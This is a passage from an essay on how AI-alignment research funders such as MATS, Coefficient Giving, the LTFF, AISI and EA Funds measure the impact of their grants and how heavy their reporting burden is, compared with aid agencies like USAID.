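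Headcounts depend on who is included in the total. In the earlier advertisement, about 80% of MATS alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. The later one gives the same 80%, but only for alumni who graduated before 2025. If 300 of 500 alumni had graduated by then, the first figure would mean 400 people, and the second would mean 240 plus an unknown number of the other 200. It is reasonable to leave out recent graduates who are still looking for work, as long as nobody applies the percentage to all alumni. Estimates of the whole field's size depend on similar choices, such as whether to include students, part-time researchers and people in policy.

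A headcount also depends on what counts as safety work. In a 2024 survey, one of the MATS alumni described working as a postdoc on other topics and thinking about alignment in their spare time. Three who had completed the programme said they were working on AI capabilities, which much of the field hopes to make safe. An unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey puts all 11 respondents from one cohort at AI safety organisations and 91% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Unless nearly all of them had two jobs, the categories must overlap. Safety work at such a company may reduce the risk from its models, help it to sell them, or both, and a headcount cannot distinguish these cases.

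Successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer the survey, according to the same analysis. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their research skills (32 people) and strengthening their CVs (30). The difference matters to a funder because better skills add to what the field can do, while a better CV may only help one good candidate get a job that another would have taken.

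About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 programme, and mentors ranked the applicants who reached the last stage. MATS could learn roughly what the fellowship added by following those who narrowly missed a place as well as those who narrowly got one.

### How closely the funders resemble aid agencies

Natsios began with the bodies that oversaw USAID. Coefficient Giving has very little outside oversight. No congressional committee or inspector general tells its staff what to count. Outside partners carry out legal checks before paying, but more than 99.5% of the grants its leadership has conditionally approved have gone ahead.

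The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the LTFF, was a more demanding overseer. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's departing lead describes gradually limiting which grants to consider because of what the charity could handle. Grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy advocacy took more time and carried more legal risk, but they were often the ones the lead found most exciting. This one person's account matches Natsios's description of officers who avoided whatever auditors disliked well, except that the pressure came from the law and the charity's reputation and had nothing to do with measuring results.

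AISI is the closest of these funders to an aid agency, because a government department pays for it. It probably asks for milestones and final reports partly because it must account for public money, though its guidance does not give that reason. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, exercises a gentler kind of oversight, since it can withhold a recommendation but cannot make a fund adopt indicators. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, it evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but had not yet evaluated the LTFF's successor.

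Reporting also takes much less time than it did at USAID. Coefficient Giving estimates that a typical investigation takes about 20 hours of a grantee's time. Four two-hour check-ins over a two-year grant bring the total to 28 hours, less than 1% of one researcher's working time. Open Philanthropy put the investigation at two to ten hours in an older version of its process page, so the burden may have grown, or the first estimate may have been too low.

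AISI's rules would take a larger share of a researcher's time, especially on short projects. If a researcher on a six-month grant spends a day a month on the report and the call, then three days on the final report, reporting takes nine of about 125 working days, or 7%. The researcher may also spend up to four weeks revising the proposal with an adviser before AISI decides. These assumptions are open to dispute, but even doubling the 7% would leave it far below the six or seven months a year that reviews and planning dominated in Schofield's account of USAID.

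It is harder to tell whether funders prefer work whose results can be counted. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 areas. It starred eight as favourites, nearly all involving experiments on language models. It set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more intelligent than people. This resembles the pattern Natsios described in foreign aid. But the funder said the list favoured areas its evaluators knew. Conceptual work is also hard to judge, so a funder could reasonably be wary of it without preferring countable results.

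AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick results and long-term change. It also recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while the wider coalition suggested six to 24 months. A researcher with an idea that needs three years of thought would have to promise only part of it or apply elsewhere. Monthly payment in arrears adds to this pressure because it rewards milestones that a researcher is sure of reaching. Under the multitask model, people put more effort into what is rewarded. Finding out whether funders neglect work that is hard to count would require comparing rejected proposals with accepted ones of similar quality.

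Funders openly invite applicants to adapt their plans to what the funder asks for. Open Philanthropy advised researchers with more than one idea to choose a starred topic if they could. AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant an expert to help rework the proposal. Both practices may improve the research, and neither resembles Eyben making up a number. Rosario León's group concealed its real aims from its donor. A funder's rules can't show whether alignment researchers do the same, but an anonymous survey might.

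EA Funds, one of these funders, has made a version of Eyben's complaint. When it launched the Transformative AI Fund to succeed the LTFF, it said that much early funding starts from a funder's view of what should exist. It keeps applications open to everyone because it expects many of its best grants to be for things it would not have known to request. This gives researchers more say over what counts as useful work. Eyben would probably ask about the people who will have to live with the AI systems, and open applications do little for them.

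### The opposite risk

Natsios wanted experts to use their judgement, take risks and write fewer reports. Private alignment funders already work much like this, so they are more likely to evaluate too little than too much.

Davis acknowledged that Open Philanthropy could seldom tell whether a grant had worked. Most grants for policy or for building up a field neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed. Its work on chicken welfare produced results that could be counted, and alignment funders have no equivalent. Over 200 American companies pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens after campaigns that Open Philanthropy had largely funded, and the pledges covered about 225 million birds. Even then, Davis thought that much or all of this might have happened without the money.

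When a grant comes up for renewal, investigators score the predictions they made at the start. This is useful, but people tend to judge their own decisions generously. Personal ties make it harder still to be objective. A reader of the LTFF's closing announcement pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

A belief in hits-based giving can also excuse poor choices. Suppose a funder expects one grant in ten to be a great success. If that estimate is right, there is still a 12% chance that none of its first 20 grants succeeds, so such a result may be bad luck. The chance of no successes in 50 grants is only about 0.5%, which makes bad luck a poor explanation. The funder can only calculate this if it wrote down beforehand what would count as a success and someone later checked the results.

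The LTFF's 820 grants would be enough for such a study. Outside researchers could take a random sample of 100, interview the recipients, read the work and ask AI companies and other researchers whether they had used it. This would test the fund's judgement without monitoring every grantee or rewarding anyone for a paper count. It would also help the new team, because the departing lead thought the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, who have now left.

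Another team at Coefficient Giving shows that a funder can ask for evidence without much paperwork. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, applicants list their goals for the next two years and the key results for measuring progress, then revisit both when they apply for renewal. Some grantees must also send reports for legal reasons. Staff keep these reports short and ignore them when deciding on renewal, so grantees have no reason to make them look impressive.

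The Transformative AI Fund intends to be more open than most. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* tells donors that the fund's team tracks applicants' outcomes. The fund has promised quarterly public reports that assess its impact, starting before the end of 2026, though it expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing. After three months it can report how quickly it answers applicants and what it has paid for, but any impact in the early reports will have to come from grants that the LTFF made.
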